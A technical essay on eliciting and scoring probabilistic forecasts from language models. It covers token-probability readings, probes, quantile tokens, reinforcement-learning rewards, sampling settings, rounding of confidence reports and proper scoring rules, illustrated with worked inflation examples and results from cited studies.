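For numeric forecasts, a designer can get around the limit by assuming a shape for the distribution. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, fit a normal curve to the samples and apply the log score to that curve. The usual version of this score favors forecasts with more samples, so they derive a corrected one whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples. But a forecast with two clusters or heavy tails no longer gets credit for its actual shape, though capturing that shape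 was one of the main reasons for using samples.

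## The case for reading the distribution from inside the model

Sampling a model's answers only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. Before writing each token (a word, part of a word, or one or more digits), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A designer who can see these probabilities doesn't have to count answers over many rollouts or ask the model to describe its uncertainty.

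Reading the probabilities from inside the model also makes the log score easy to compute, because the designer can read the probability of even a very unlikely answer without waiting for a rollout to produce that answer.

Pretraining also gives some reason to expect these probabilities to be informative, because it minimizes the log score of each next token and so rewards honest probabilities. But these are probabilities of which text comes next in the training data, which isn't the same as what will happen in the world. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return probabilities, notes that neither pretraining nor later training on human preferences requires an answer's probability to match how often it is right.

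### From digits to a density

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes inflation forecasts one digit at a time, and its answers follow the earlier belief (mean 3.0, standard deviation 0.4) rounded to one decimal place. The probability of "3.4" is then

P("3") × P("4" after "3.") = 0.541 × 0.112 = 0.0605,

if the decimal point and the end of the answer are certain. The log penalties of the digits add up to 0.61 + 2.19 = 2.81, the same as scoring the rounded value directly. Dividing 0.0605 by the width of the rounding interval, 0.1, gives the density of 0.605 from the earlier example. To find the chance of a rate above 3.2%, the designer adds up the probabilities of all the strings above it.

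This approach began in 2023 with LLMTime, which wrote a time series as text and used a model's continuation as the forecast. In 2024, LLM Processes also let the forecast depend on a text description.

A number can be written in several ways, which splits its probability among several strings. The belief gives 3.5% a probability of 0.046. If the model writes half of those answers as "3.50", the string "3.5" gets only 0.023, and 3.4% looks 2.6 times as likely as 3.5% instead of 1.3 times. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 does not correct this ratio. The designer has to add up the probabilities of all the spellings or specify one format in the prompt.

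### Reading option letters

Named outcomes can have letters instead. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the designer reads the model's raw scores for those letters, called *logits*, at the point where the answer would begin. With logits z and a temperature T, the probability of option k is

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reads the distribution this way for a family of *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each listed option. Jev, a commercial service from TypeSafe, made the format popular in 2026.

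The temperature corrects overconfidence and can be fitted on questions with known answers. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) did this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a small model that routes legal documents. On a separate set of synthetic questions, the model's average confidence fell from 0.865 to 0.698, close to its accuracy of 0.678, and its calibration error fell from 0.188 to 0.033. On public data, the same temperature made the log score worse, raising it from 0.123 to 0.232 in one test with four options. A temperature that works for one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

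Using letters also makes the probabilities depend on the order of the options. In a related test, Antunes and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open model, without further training and scored each option by the probability of its text. Shuffling the options changed the model's answer on 41% of 905 questions and moved some probabilities by as much as 0.48. Their own model avoids this because its design prevents each option's position from affecting how the others are processed. With an ordinary language model, a designer can average the probabilities over several orders.

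A more basic obstacle is that many commercial interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Methods that use the model's internal activations need still more access.

### Probes that predict the model's own answers

Reading digits gives the probability of one string at a time, so recovering a whole distribution can take many passes. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether the distribution can be recovered before the model writes any digits. The study used a *probe*, a small network that takes another model's internal activations as input.

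The model was Llama-2-7B, which writes each digit as a separate token. For each time series, the procedure was:

- Feed the series to the model as text and record the activations at the last token in eight layers.
- Sample 100 answers for the next number.
- Train the probe to predict seven quantiles of those answers, from 2.5% to 97.5%, using the quantile score.

Because the numbers ranged from fractions to thousands, the probe predicted the order of magnitude first and then the value on that scale. On synthetic series, its 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers, depending on the scale of the data. A related probe for the mean predicted the next value in the series about as accurately as averaging 20 to 25 samples.

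The probe transferred less well to new data. When it was trained and tested on the same collection of real datasets, its 90% ranges covered 88.5% of the model's answers. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% when the training data were entirely synthetic. Each model also requires its own probe, and training one requires the sampling that the probe is meant to replace.

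These coverage figures measure how often the range contains the model's answers, not how often it contains the actual outcome. The quantile score is lowest at a quantile of the distribution that supplies the training targets, which here is the model's own answers. If a model's inflation answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 when a calibrated forecast would have 0.4, a perfect probe gives a 90% range of 2.67 to 3.33. That range holds 90% of the model's answers but only 59% of outcomes. The probe can replace sampling and takes less compute, but it reproduces any overconfidence in the samples.

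Training the same probe on actual results would give it a different target, the distribution of outcomes among questions with similar activations. The probe could then correct the model's overconfidence, but it would need many resolved questions. Its ranges would also be separate forecasts and would no longer show what the model would have answered.

### Quantile tokens trained on observed values

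Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, trained on observed values and changed the language model itself. They added 99 special tokens to the end of the input, one for each percentile from 1% to 99%, whereas an earlier design attached a separate output, or *head*, for each quantile to the model's final activation. Each special token can draw on different parts of the text, and a shared formula turns its final activation into a number.

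One task was to predict an Airbnb listing's prices from its description, with about 768,000 listings for training. The other was to predict how long a question on the programming site Stack Overflow would take to get answers, with about 47,000 questions. Both designs also received eight similar examples with their observed distributions. The table gives the CRPS skill, which is the proportional improvement in CRPS over a forecast that ignores the text.

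| Model and task | Separate heads | Quantile tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Airbnb | 0.459 | **0.468** |
| Qwen3-4B, Airbnb | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Qwen3-8B, Airbnb | **0.480** | 0.470 |
| Qwen3-4B, Stack Overflow | 0.300 | **0.338** |

Quantile tokens clearly helped on the smaller and harder dataset but made little difference on the larger one. The similar examples mattered more on Stack Overflow, where the separate heads had a skill of only 0.067 without those examples.

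Zhu and colleagues put more weight on the width of the ranges, which were much narrower with quantile tokens. They also compared two training losses for the quantiles, using the 4-billion-parameter model on Airbnb, and the results suggest that the narrower ranges were not an improvement.

| Training loss | Average error of the quantiles | Width of the 95% range, relative to the median price | CRPS skill |
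|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap to each listing's own quantiles | 27% | 4% | 0.468 |
| Quantile score on those quantiles | 33% | 151% | **0.533** |

They prefer the first loss and call the wide ranges from the second impractical. But if the predicted quantiles are wrong by 27% on average, a range only 4% wide will usually miss, and the wide ranges have a better CRPS.

To see why the losses differ, suppose two listings have identical descriptions, but one always costs $80 a night and the other always costs $120. Every quantile of the first listing's prices is 80, and every quantile of the second's is 120. Minimizing the squared gap to these targets gives 100 at every level, a forecast with no spread. Minimizing the absolute gap does no better, because every value from 80 to 120 scores equally well at every level. Minimizing the quantile score gives 80 at the low levels and 120 at the high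 ones, which is the right forecast for someone who has read only the description. Forecasts fitted with the first two losses reflect how much a typical listing's price varies but leave out the uncertainty about which listing it is.

### The reward "correct minus stated probability"

A model that returns option probabilities can also learn by reinforcement learning. It samples one option a from its own distribution p and gets the reward

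r = c_a − p_a,

where c_a is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. Antunes and colleagues trace this reward to eve-rlcd, a small open model. It resembles the earlier idea of subtracting the share of other rollouts that gave the same answer, except that the probability comes straight from the model.

Suppose the model is forecasting what will add most to inflation. It gives a probability of 0.50 to housing, 0.25 to energy, 0.15 to food and 0.10 to something else, and the answer turns out to be housing. Sampling housing earns +0.50 and sampling energy earns −0.25. If the model gives an option probability p and its true probability is q, the average reward for sampling it is again q − p, so training moves p toward q.

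The expected policy-gradient update takes two steps to derive. Each option is sampled with probability p_a, and p_a × ∇ log p_a = ∇p_a, so

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier score over the list, pointing downhill.

The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number, although the reward depends on p_a. Choosing the probabilities that maximize the average reward, Σ p(q − p), would give a different answer. With K options, the maximum is at p = q/2 + 1/(2K), halfway between the true probabilities and a uniform guess, so a yes/no event with a 31% chance would get a forecast of 40.5%. The average reward is zero when p = q, so a rising average reward during training does not show that the forecasts are improving.

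*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), a model that answers questions about sound, avoids this with a reward whose expected value equals the negative of the penalty. It also adds a ranked-probability term for answers on an ordered scale.

### Training directly on the known outcome

Sampling an option is necessary only when the designer can't see the outcomes of the other options. In the example from Antunes and colleagues, sending a court document to one department reveals only whether that department was the right one. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a sampled Brier reward for such cases, in which the model's training data record an action and its result.

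Once a forecasting question resolves, the result shows whether each option was right, so the designer can compute −ln p for the outcome and pass its gradient back through the network without sampling. This matters most when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives 99% to the wrong option, 32 sampled answers will all be the same 72% of the time. Subtracting the group's mean reward then leaves every advantage at zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The gradient of the direct log score pushes the model strongly toward the right answer in every such case.

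Antunes and colleagues chose direct training because it has the same optimum as the sampled reward without the sampling noise. Their loss adds the Brier score to the log score so that a few mislabeled examples can't dominate. For ordered levels, it uses the ranked score instead of the Brier score. They did not run the sampled reward for comparison.

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained two versions of a typed decision model that applies the same layers up to eight times before it answers. One version trained for 1,000 steps on the log score plus the Brier score. The other switched after 200 steps to the reward above, with 32 sampled answers per question.

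| | Log score plus Brier score | Sampled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.093 | **0.076** |
| Confident answers when the key evidence was missing | **17.5%** | 21.6% |

After a short supervised start, learning from sampled answers gave practically the same accuracy as training on the direct loss. The difference in calibration is harder to interpret, because the sampled reward follows the Brier score alone while the direct loss also includes the log score. In a third version, Gan and colleagues dropped the Brier term and trained directly on the log score. Its accuracy was 71.6% and its calibration error was 0.104, the worst of the three. The choice of score may therefore explain more of the difference in calibration than sampling does. The questions were reading, logic and knowledge tasks, not forecasts of future events.

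They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation would spoil the reward. With two options, the divided advantages depend only on which answer earned more and how often the model sampled each, not on how far the stated probability was from the outcome.

### One chain of reasoning is not the average over chains

When an answer is read from a single pass, the model can't write out its reasoning first. Gan and colleagues tested Jev on puzzles in which each person says that another is honest or lying. Its accuracy was 100% on chains of one statement, 62.5% on chains of three, and about chance on chains of six or more.

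The designer can let the model reason first and read the probabilities afterward, but the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model happened to write. The model's overall forecast is the average over all the chains of reasoning it might have produced. As with written forecasts, scatter between chains adds regret. If half of the chains end at a 60% chance of inflation above 3.2%, half end at a 2% chance, and the true chance is their average, 31%, then reading a single chain has an expected log regret of 0.39. Averaging over many chains removes this regret but again requires many samples.

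Zhuang and colleagues combine readings from before and after one chain of reasoning. If the first reading gives any option at least 90%, that reading is final. Otherwise the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, and the final forecast weights the first reading 25% and the second 75%. In one example, a model applying a company's rules to a request for data first gave "escalate" 0.567 and "approve" 0.408. After reasoning, it found the exception that made "approve" correct.

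On 7,800 questions of this kind, the largest model answered 39% directly, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%. To train the reasoning, a frozen copy of the model provided the probabilities before and after each chain of reasoning, and the reward was the improvement in a proper score, minus a penalty for length. The answers to these questions can be computed, so a good chain should end near certainty, but a chain that ends near certainty about next month's inflation is more likely to have overlooked something.

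In a small test of averaging, Gan and colleagues took a reading from the looped model after each of its eight loops. The model's confidence rose with more loops on both right and wrong answers. Averaging all eight readings cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 71.8%.

### Sampling settings change the forecast

Designers who sample answers rarely draw from the model's exact probabilities. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. *Top-p* sampling then draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The table applies a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 to the inflation list, treating each item as a single token.

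| | Housing | Energy | Food | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.8, then top-p 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0 |

An outcome with a 10% chance can no longer be sampled. When a model writes a number digit by digit, the cut applies at every digit. For the inflation forecast, these settings reduce the standard deviation of the model's answers from 0.40 to 0.30, and it never writes a figure below 2.4 or above 3.6, even though its own probabilities put about 10% of outcomes outside that range. A score computed from such samples therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

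### Llama models on growing epidemics

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used exactly these settings in an experiment on scale and later training. They compared Llama-3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each in a *base* version, which has only been pretrained, and an *instruct* version, which has been further trained to follow instructions.

The main test used 100 simulated epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. The models received 60 steps of growth as plain numbers, with no instructions, and continued the series as in LLMTime. A second set of 100 series followed a linear trend without a crash. For each series, the researchers drew ten continuations and computed the CRPS with a correction for the small number of samples. The table gives the median CRPS at step 210.

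| | Epidemics | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 5.4 |

On epidemics, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and instruction training increased the errors sharply. The instruct version's penalty was at least ten times the base version's on 41% of epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger one. The models kept predicting exponential growth long after the simulated cases had fallen. The gap between the versions had not yet appeared at step 16.

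The sampling settings may have contributed to this. Suppose a model gives growth a 2% chance of ending at each step, and a single token would mark the end. By its probabilities, growth is 98.6% likely to end within 210 steps. But top-p sampling at 0.9 removes that token every time, so growth never ends in any of the ten continuations. Merrill and colleagues used the same settings for all four models, but top-p sampling removes different amounts from different distributions, and it could remove more of the probability that growth ends from a model with more concentrated probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the larger and instruction-trained models forecast worse when sampled this way, but not that their internal probabilities were worse.

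Their wider finding doesn't depend on these settings. In a separate test on simulated epidemics, where 27 models each wrote five quantiles, the more capable models again had a worse CRPS. To separate the internal probabilities from the sampling, someone would have to repeat the Llama experiment at a temperature of 1 without top-p, or score the token probabilities of the true continuation directly.

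## How much precision is lost in rounded and binned reports

A language model that writes its forecasts as text usually picks round numbers, so it may write 5% whether its evidence supports 3% or 7%. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for forecasting agents, prompts models to be granular because "precision is where forecasting skill lives", though its example is distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7, which multiples of 10% already allow. Others argue that errors of judgment are so much larger than rounding errors that finer numbers hardly help. Regret can settle part of the dispute because it measures the loss from each rounded report.

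### The best report on a grid

If a model can report only multiples of 5%, its best choice is the multiple with the least regret. Beliefs of 3% and 7% both lead to a report of 5%, so the score gives the model no reason to distinguish between them.

Under the Brier score, regret is the squared gap, so the nearest grid point is best. Under the log score, the best report switches from a to the next point b where their regrets are equal, at

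q = ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) / [ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + ln(b/a)].

A forecaster choosing between reporting 5% and 10% should switch to 10% at a belief of 7.2% under the log score, compared with 7.5% under the Brier score. Someone who believes 7.4% should report 5% under the Brier score and 10% under the log score. The scores differ more at the end of the scale. A forecaster who believes 2% should round down to 0% under the Brier score, but reporting 0% under the log score risks an infinite penalty, so the forecaster should report 5% for any belief above zero and below 7.2%.

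| True probability | Report | Brier regret | Log regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 7% | 5% | 0.0004 | 0.0038 |
| 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The last two rows have the same two-point error and the same Brier regret, but the log regret is almost five times as large at 7%. For small errors the log regret is about (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so the regret from a given error grows as q approaches 0 or 1. Allowing reports in single percentage points helps a lot at the bottom of the scale. The forecaster who believes 0.1% can then write 1%, which cuts the log regret from 0.046 to 0.007.

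### How many outcomes it takes to reward a finer report

If true probabilities are spread evenly between grid points, the average squared rounding error is the square of the grid spacing divided by 12. For a 5% grid, that is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002. The Brier score would be lower by this amount on average if forecasters reported the true probabilities instead of rounding them.

Such a small gain is hard to see in real outcomes. Reporting r instead of the true probability q changes the Brier penalty by

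(r − q)(r + q − 2y),

which has mean (r − q)² and standard deviation 2|r − q|√(q(1 − q)). For questions with about a 30% chance of yes, the standard deviation is about 0.013, so about 4,000 outcomes are needed before the average gain equals one standard error. Two standard errors take about 16,000. These figures assume that both reports face the same outcomes. If each were scored on its own set of questions, each set would need about 1.5 million.

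In their 2026 experiments, Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 questions, 28.5% of which resolved yes. A gain of 0.0002 would be about half a standard error on a test of that size. Training on the Brier score improved the model's score by 0.021, about 100 times as much. Changing only the random seed moved the trained models' scores by 0.003 to 0.005.

The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose the true probability is 31% and two rollouts report 30% and 31%. The second has the better expected score, by 0.0001. But it scores 0.0061 worse if the answer is no and 0.0139 better if the answer is yes, so it takes about 8,600 comparable outcomes for the expected advantage to equal one standard error of the average difference. Turtel and colleagues had fewer training questions than that, 7,076.

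Large relative errors on rare events take fewer outcomes to detect. The number of outcomes needed for one standard error is 4q(1 − q)/(r − q)², which is about 2,500 for distinguishing 52% from 50% but only 87 for distinguishing 2% from 5%. A single occurrence can still reverse the evidence. Under the log score, a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gains slightly on one who says 1% each time the event doesn't happen, but one occurrence cancels the gains from about 250 non-occurrences.

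### How language models round

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the numbers they gave were multiples of five. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports.

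Models still favored multiples of five when the setup changed. At a sampling temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 gave them 88% of the time. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of reports, and one model gave numbers well outside the scale 21% of the time.

Rounding was a small part of the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. The Brier regret on those questions is at least 0.21² = 0.044, about 200 times the average regret from rounding to a 5% grid. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a confidence of 95, for a regret of at least 0.01 on those questions.

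Confidence in quiz answers clusters near the top of the scale, so these figures may not apply to forecasts of events. In the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, training shifted many forecasts toward low probabilities, where rounding worsens the log score most.

Coarse reports also limit which confidence thresholds users can choose. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. It used eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. A user who discarded the least confident 23.6% of labels would have 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to discard 39.7%, because no threshold would discard a share between the two.

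### Numerals that never appear in a rollout

Training on a proper score may not teach a model to use numbers it never reports, because the policy-gradient update averages over sampled rollouts. If no rollout ends in "7%", no term in that average directly raises the probability of "7%", however well that answer would have scored.

The exact expected update shows the same problem for numerals that are merely rare. If the model writes numeral k with probability π_k, the expected push on that numeral's logit is

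π_k × (expected reward for k − average reward).

For the same reward advantage, a numeral with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a push 5,000 times weaker than one with a probability of one half. Turtel and colleagues' settings of 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, produce 51,200 rollouts, so that numeral would appear about five times. Its probability can still rise indirectly, because numerals share digits and parameters and because probability taken from one numeral goes to the others.

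*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this problem in practice. Before training, fewer than 5% of the models' stated confidences were below 0.5. As Qwen3-8B trained on the reward of Damani and colleagues, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty on confidence, the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. The model changed how often it stated each of a few common values until its average confidence was about right, but it didn't learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that writes only 0.60 and 0.95 can match an average accuracy of 70% by writing 0.60 in 71% of cases, even if it chooses those cases at random.

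*ConfTuner* (2025) converts the model's logits for a fixed set of confidence tokens, such as 0 to 100, into probabilities. A designer can then calculate the expected Brier penalty over the whole set and update every numeral's logit at once. This avoids sampling noise, but the gradient on each logit is still proportional to the numeral's current probability, π_k, so a very rare numeral gains probability slowly. Supervised training on examples that contain the numeral works faster, because the log score's gradient on the target's logit is 1 − π_k, which is close to 1 when the numeral is rare.

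Another approach is to reward variety. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one bonus for confidences in underused parts of the scale and another for values that few other responses share. The aim is to rank answers by confidence, which is easier with more distinct values. In forecasting, such bonuses weaken the incentive to report honestly. Under the Brier score, a bonus of b for a different number can make it worthwhile to move up to √b away from the true probability, so a bonus of 0.01 could justify an error of 10 percentage points.

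### What human forecasters lose by rounding

The largest study of rounding, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 human volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers could use any whole percentage, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of 10% and 25% were other multiples of 5%.

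Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. The seven-bin scale corresponds to terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely" in intelligence reports, the three-bin scale to low, medium and high confidence, and the two-bin scale to phrases such as "we judge". The table gives the percentage increase in the Brier score. The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

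| Number of equal bins | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters look very large partly because their Brier scores were so low. Their median score was 0.032, and 10% of that is about 0.003.

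Most of the superforecasters' loss came from forecasts at the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven bins raised their median penalty by 32% for forecasts below 14%, compared with 1% for forecasts near 50%. For the volunteers as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Many of these forecasts were overconfident, and rounding moved them toward the middle.

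The study gives strong evidence against using vague verbal categories, but only weak evidence for reporting single percentage points. On average, rounding superforecasters' forecasts caused a statistically detectable loss when it left fewer than about 11 bins, each about 9 points wide. Eleven bins is a lower limit, because small losses are hard to detect with a few hundred questions. People who avoided multiples of 10% didn't lose significantly more from rounding than others with similar accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier work by Mellers and colleagues finding that superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points, but adds that finer reports don't automatically improve Brier scores.

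For yes-or-no questions, then, the effect of rounding is usually negligible, provided the model uses the whole scale. Rounding is more likely to limit accuracy on rare events, especially under the log score. If a model's lowest nonzero report is 5%, better evidence about a 1-in-1,000 disaster can't improve its forecast.

### Long lists of unlikely outcomes

Lists often contain many rare events at once. Take the earlier example of a favorite with a 60% chance and twenty long shots with 2% each. On a 5% grid, the long shots must share 40%, so eight of them get 5% and twelve get nothing. This is the best available report under the Brier score, and its regret is

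8 × 0.03² + 12 × 0.02² = 0.012.

That is nearly 30 times the average cost of rounding a yes-or-no forecast, measured on the same two-outcome scale.

The log score fails here because giving all 21 outcomes at least 5% would take 105%. Every allowed report therefore gives some possible outcome zero probability and has an infinite expected penalty. A floor makes the penalty finite but introduces the distortions described earlier. Reporting in single percentage points avoids the problem in this example, but not on a list with more than 100 possible outcomes.

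Relative weights are a simple alternative. The model could give the favorite a weight of 30 and each long shot a weight of 1, and a program could divide each weight by the total of 50 to get 60% and 2%. The model uses only two round numbers, and the probabilities automatically add up to 1.

### Numbers cut into bins

The designer of a binned numeric question decides how coarsely to group the outcomes. Khan and colleagues used eight bins for program speedups, with each limit about 1.4 times the one before, because they considered it hard to tell a twofold speedup from a threefold one by reading the code.

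Scores on bin probabilities are strictly proper for those probabilities, but they ignore how the forecast spreads probability within each bin. If inflation bins meet at 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.5%, a forecast gets the same score whether inflation turns out to be 3.05% or 3.45%, but may get a very different score at 3.55%. The end bins are open, so a model gets the same score for predicting 3.6% as for predicting 9%.

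The lost shape matters when someone needs a full distribution. For the usual inflation belief, with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.4, the four bins have probabilities of 0.106, 0.394, 0.394 and 0.106. If a program spreads each probability evenly over its bin and assumes that the end bins are half a point wide, like the middle ones, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.001 from its minimum of 0.226. If the program instead assumes that the end bins are two points wide, the increase is 0.010, so the guess about the open ends matters much more than the missing shape in the middle.

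### Filling in a distribution from a few quantiles

Quantiles leave similar gaps. For example, the probe built by Piskorz and colleagues does not show where the lowest and highest 2.5% of the probability lie.

This hardly matters for a quantile score, but a log score depends on the tails the designer assumes. Suppose a model reports 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 2.34, 3.00 and 3.66 for inflation. The table gives the log penalty for two high results under different assumptions about the top 5%.

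| Assumed upper tail | Rate of 3.9% | Rate of 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing above 3.66 | infinite | infinite |
| Spread evenly up to 5% | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Exponential, averaging 0.2 points above 3.66 | 2.60 | 5.60 |
| Normal curve | 2.53 | 7.03 |

At 4.5%, the penalties for the same report range from 3.29 to 7.03 under the last three tail assumptions. With straight-line interpolation between the quantiles, the CRPS at 4.5% differs by only about 3% across those three assumptions.

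Interpolation can also change which report scores best. If the program spreads probability evenly between the quantiles and from the outer quantiles to limits of 1% and 5%, the log score rewards the quantiles whose interpolated curve best fits the belief. With the median held at 3.00, the best number to report for the 95% quantile is about 3.69, although the true quantile is 3.66. The model would learn to report numbers that suit the interpolation rule. A designer who wants honest quantiles should score them directly with the quantile score.

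### Finer formats, odds, averages and mixtures

Asking models for finer numbers has not helped so far. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions. One prompt instructed four models from 2024 not to favor round numbers unnecessarily. It worsened the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The standard error was about 0.005, roughly 25 times the gain expected from no longer rounding to the nearest 5%, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit of that size.

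Other work suggests that finer formats can make confidence reports worse. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), calibration generally got worse when models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing from a set of bins. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for accuracy, on scales of different lengths. All seven models did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 5 was generally the worst. The 0-to-20 scale has steps of 5%, so it offers roughly the values the models already used.

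An odds or logarithmic scale puts the extra precision where the log score is most sensitive to rounding. A designer could offer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% at the low end. The largest log regret would then be about 0.0035 between 2% and 5%, and below 0.0001 between 0.1% and 0.2%.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested a prompt, written by superforecasters, that asked for odds. It worsened the Brier score by 0.023, a statistically significant difference. But the prompt also made the models invent related statements and estimate conditional odds for each, and the final answer was still a number from 0 to 100. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a logarithmic scale itself.

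Averaging several reports can recover values between grid points. If a model assigns an event a probability of 7% but writes 5% in three rollouts and 10% in two, the average is exactly 7%. Scoring each rollout separately would eventually remove this variation, because a report of 5% has a Brier regret of 0.0004 and a report of 10% has 0.0009. Training therefore favors writing 5% every time, which makes the average 5% too. To keep the variation, the designer would have to score the average.

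In practice, pooling forecasts helps mostly by reducing errors of judgment. Turtel and colleagues found that taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, and the Brier-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.161. The median of five round numbers is also a round number, so these gains can't come from finer reports.

A designer with access to token probabilities can compute an average confidence from one response. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this by weighting each possible digit of the stated confidence by its probability. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. Across four datasets, the method ranked answers about as well as averaging four sampled reports, while needing only one response. But the calibration error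 barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, because the extra digits don't correct overconfidence.

The method also treats the two digits as independent, because ordinary interfaces don't give the second digit's probabilities for every possible first digit. If a model is equally likely to write 49 or 50, the true average is 49.5, but the formula gives 54 when the model writes 49 and 45 when it writes 50.

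A parametric distribution, such as Mantic's mixtures over event dates, gives precise probabilities even when its parameters are round numbers. "Normal, mean 3.0, standard deviation 0.4" implies a 30.9% chance of inflation above 3.2% and a 0.13% chance of inflation above 4.2%. But rounding the parameters still affects these probabilities. Changing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the first to 34.5% and the second to 0.82%, about six times as high.

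## Whether the choice of score changes what training produces

All strictly proper scores reward forecasters most for reporting their true beliefs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on any of them should therefore lead to the same forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* comes close to those conditions in a small simulation, where the model was a table that assigned one of 99 probabilities to each of 20 categories of question. It was trained on 10,000 outcomes, about 500 per category. With a log-score reward and no division by the group's standard deviation, its calibration error fell to 0.002.

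Language model training uses few outcomes for any one kind of question and compares only a handful of rollouts at a time. The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that improves forecasts near 50% may worsen forecasts near 5%, and the score determines which effect counts more. Turtel and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that proper scores "need not behave interchangeably as training objectives".

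### How much each probability counts

For any smooth proper score on a yes-or-no question, the slope of the expected penalty in the reported probability p is

(p − q) × w(p),

where q is the true probability and w is a weight that is never negative. The weight is 2 everywhere for the Brier score, 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score and 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) for the spherical score. In the beta family of scores, the designer picks the weight. Beta(2,8) has a weight proportional to p(1 − p)⁷, which emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) has one proportional to p⁷(1 − p)⁷, which emphasizes the middle.

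The table gives each score's weight relative to its own weight at 50%.

| Score | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Spherical | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 |
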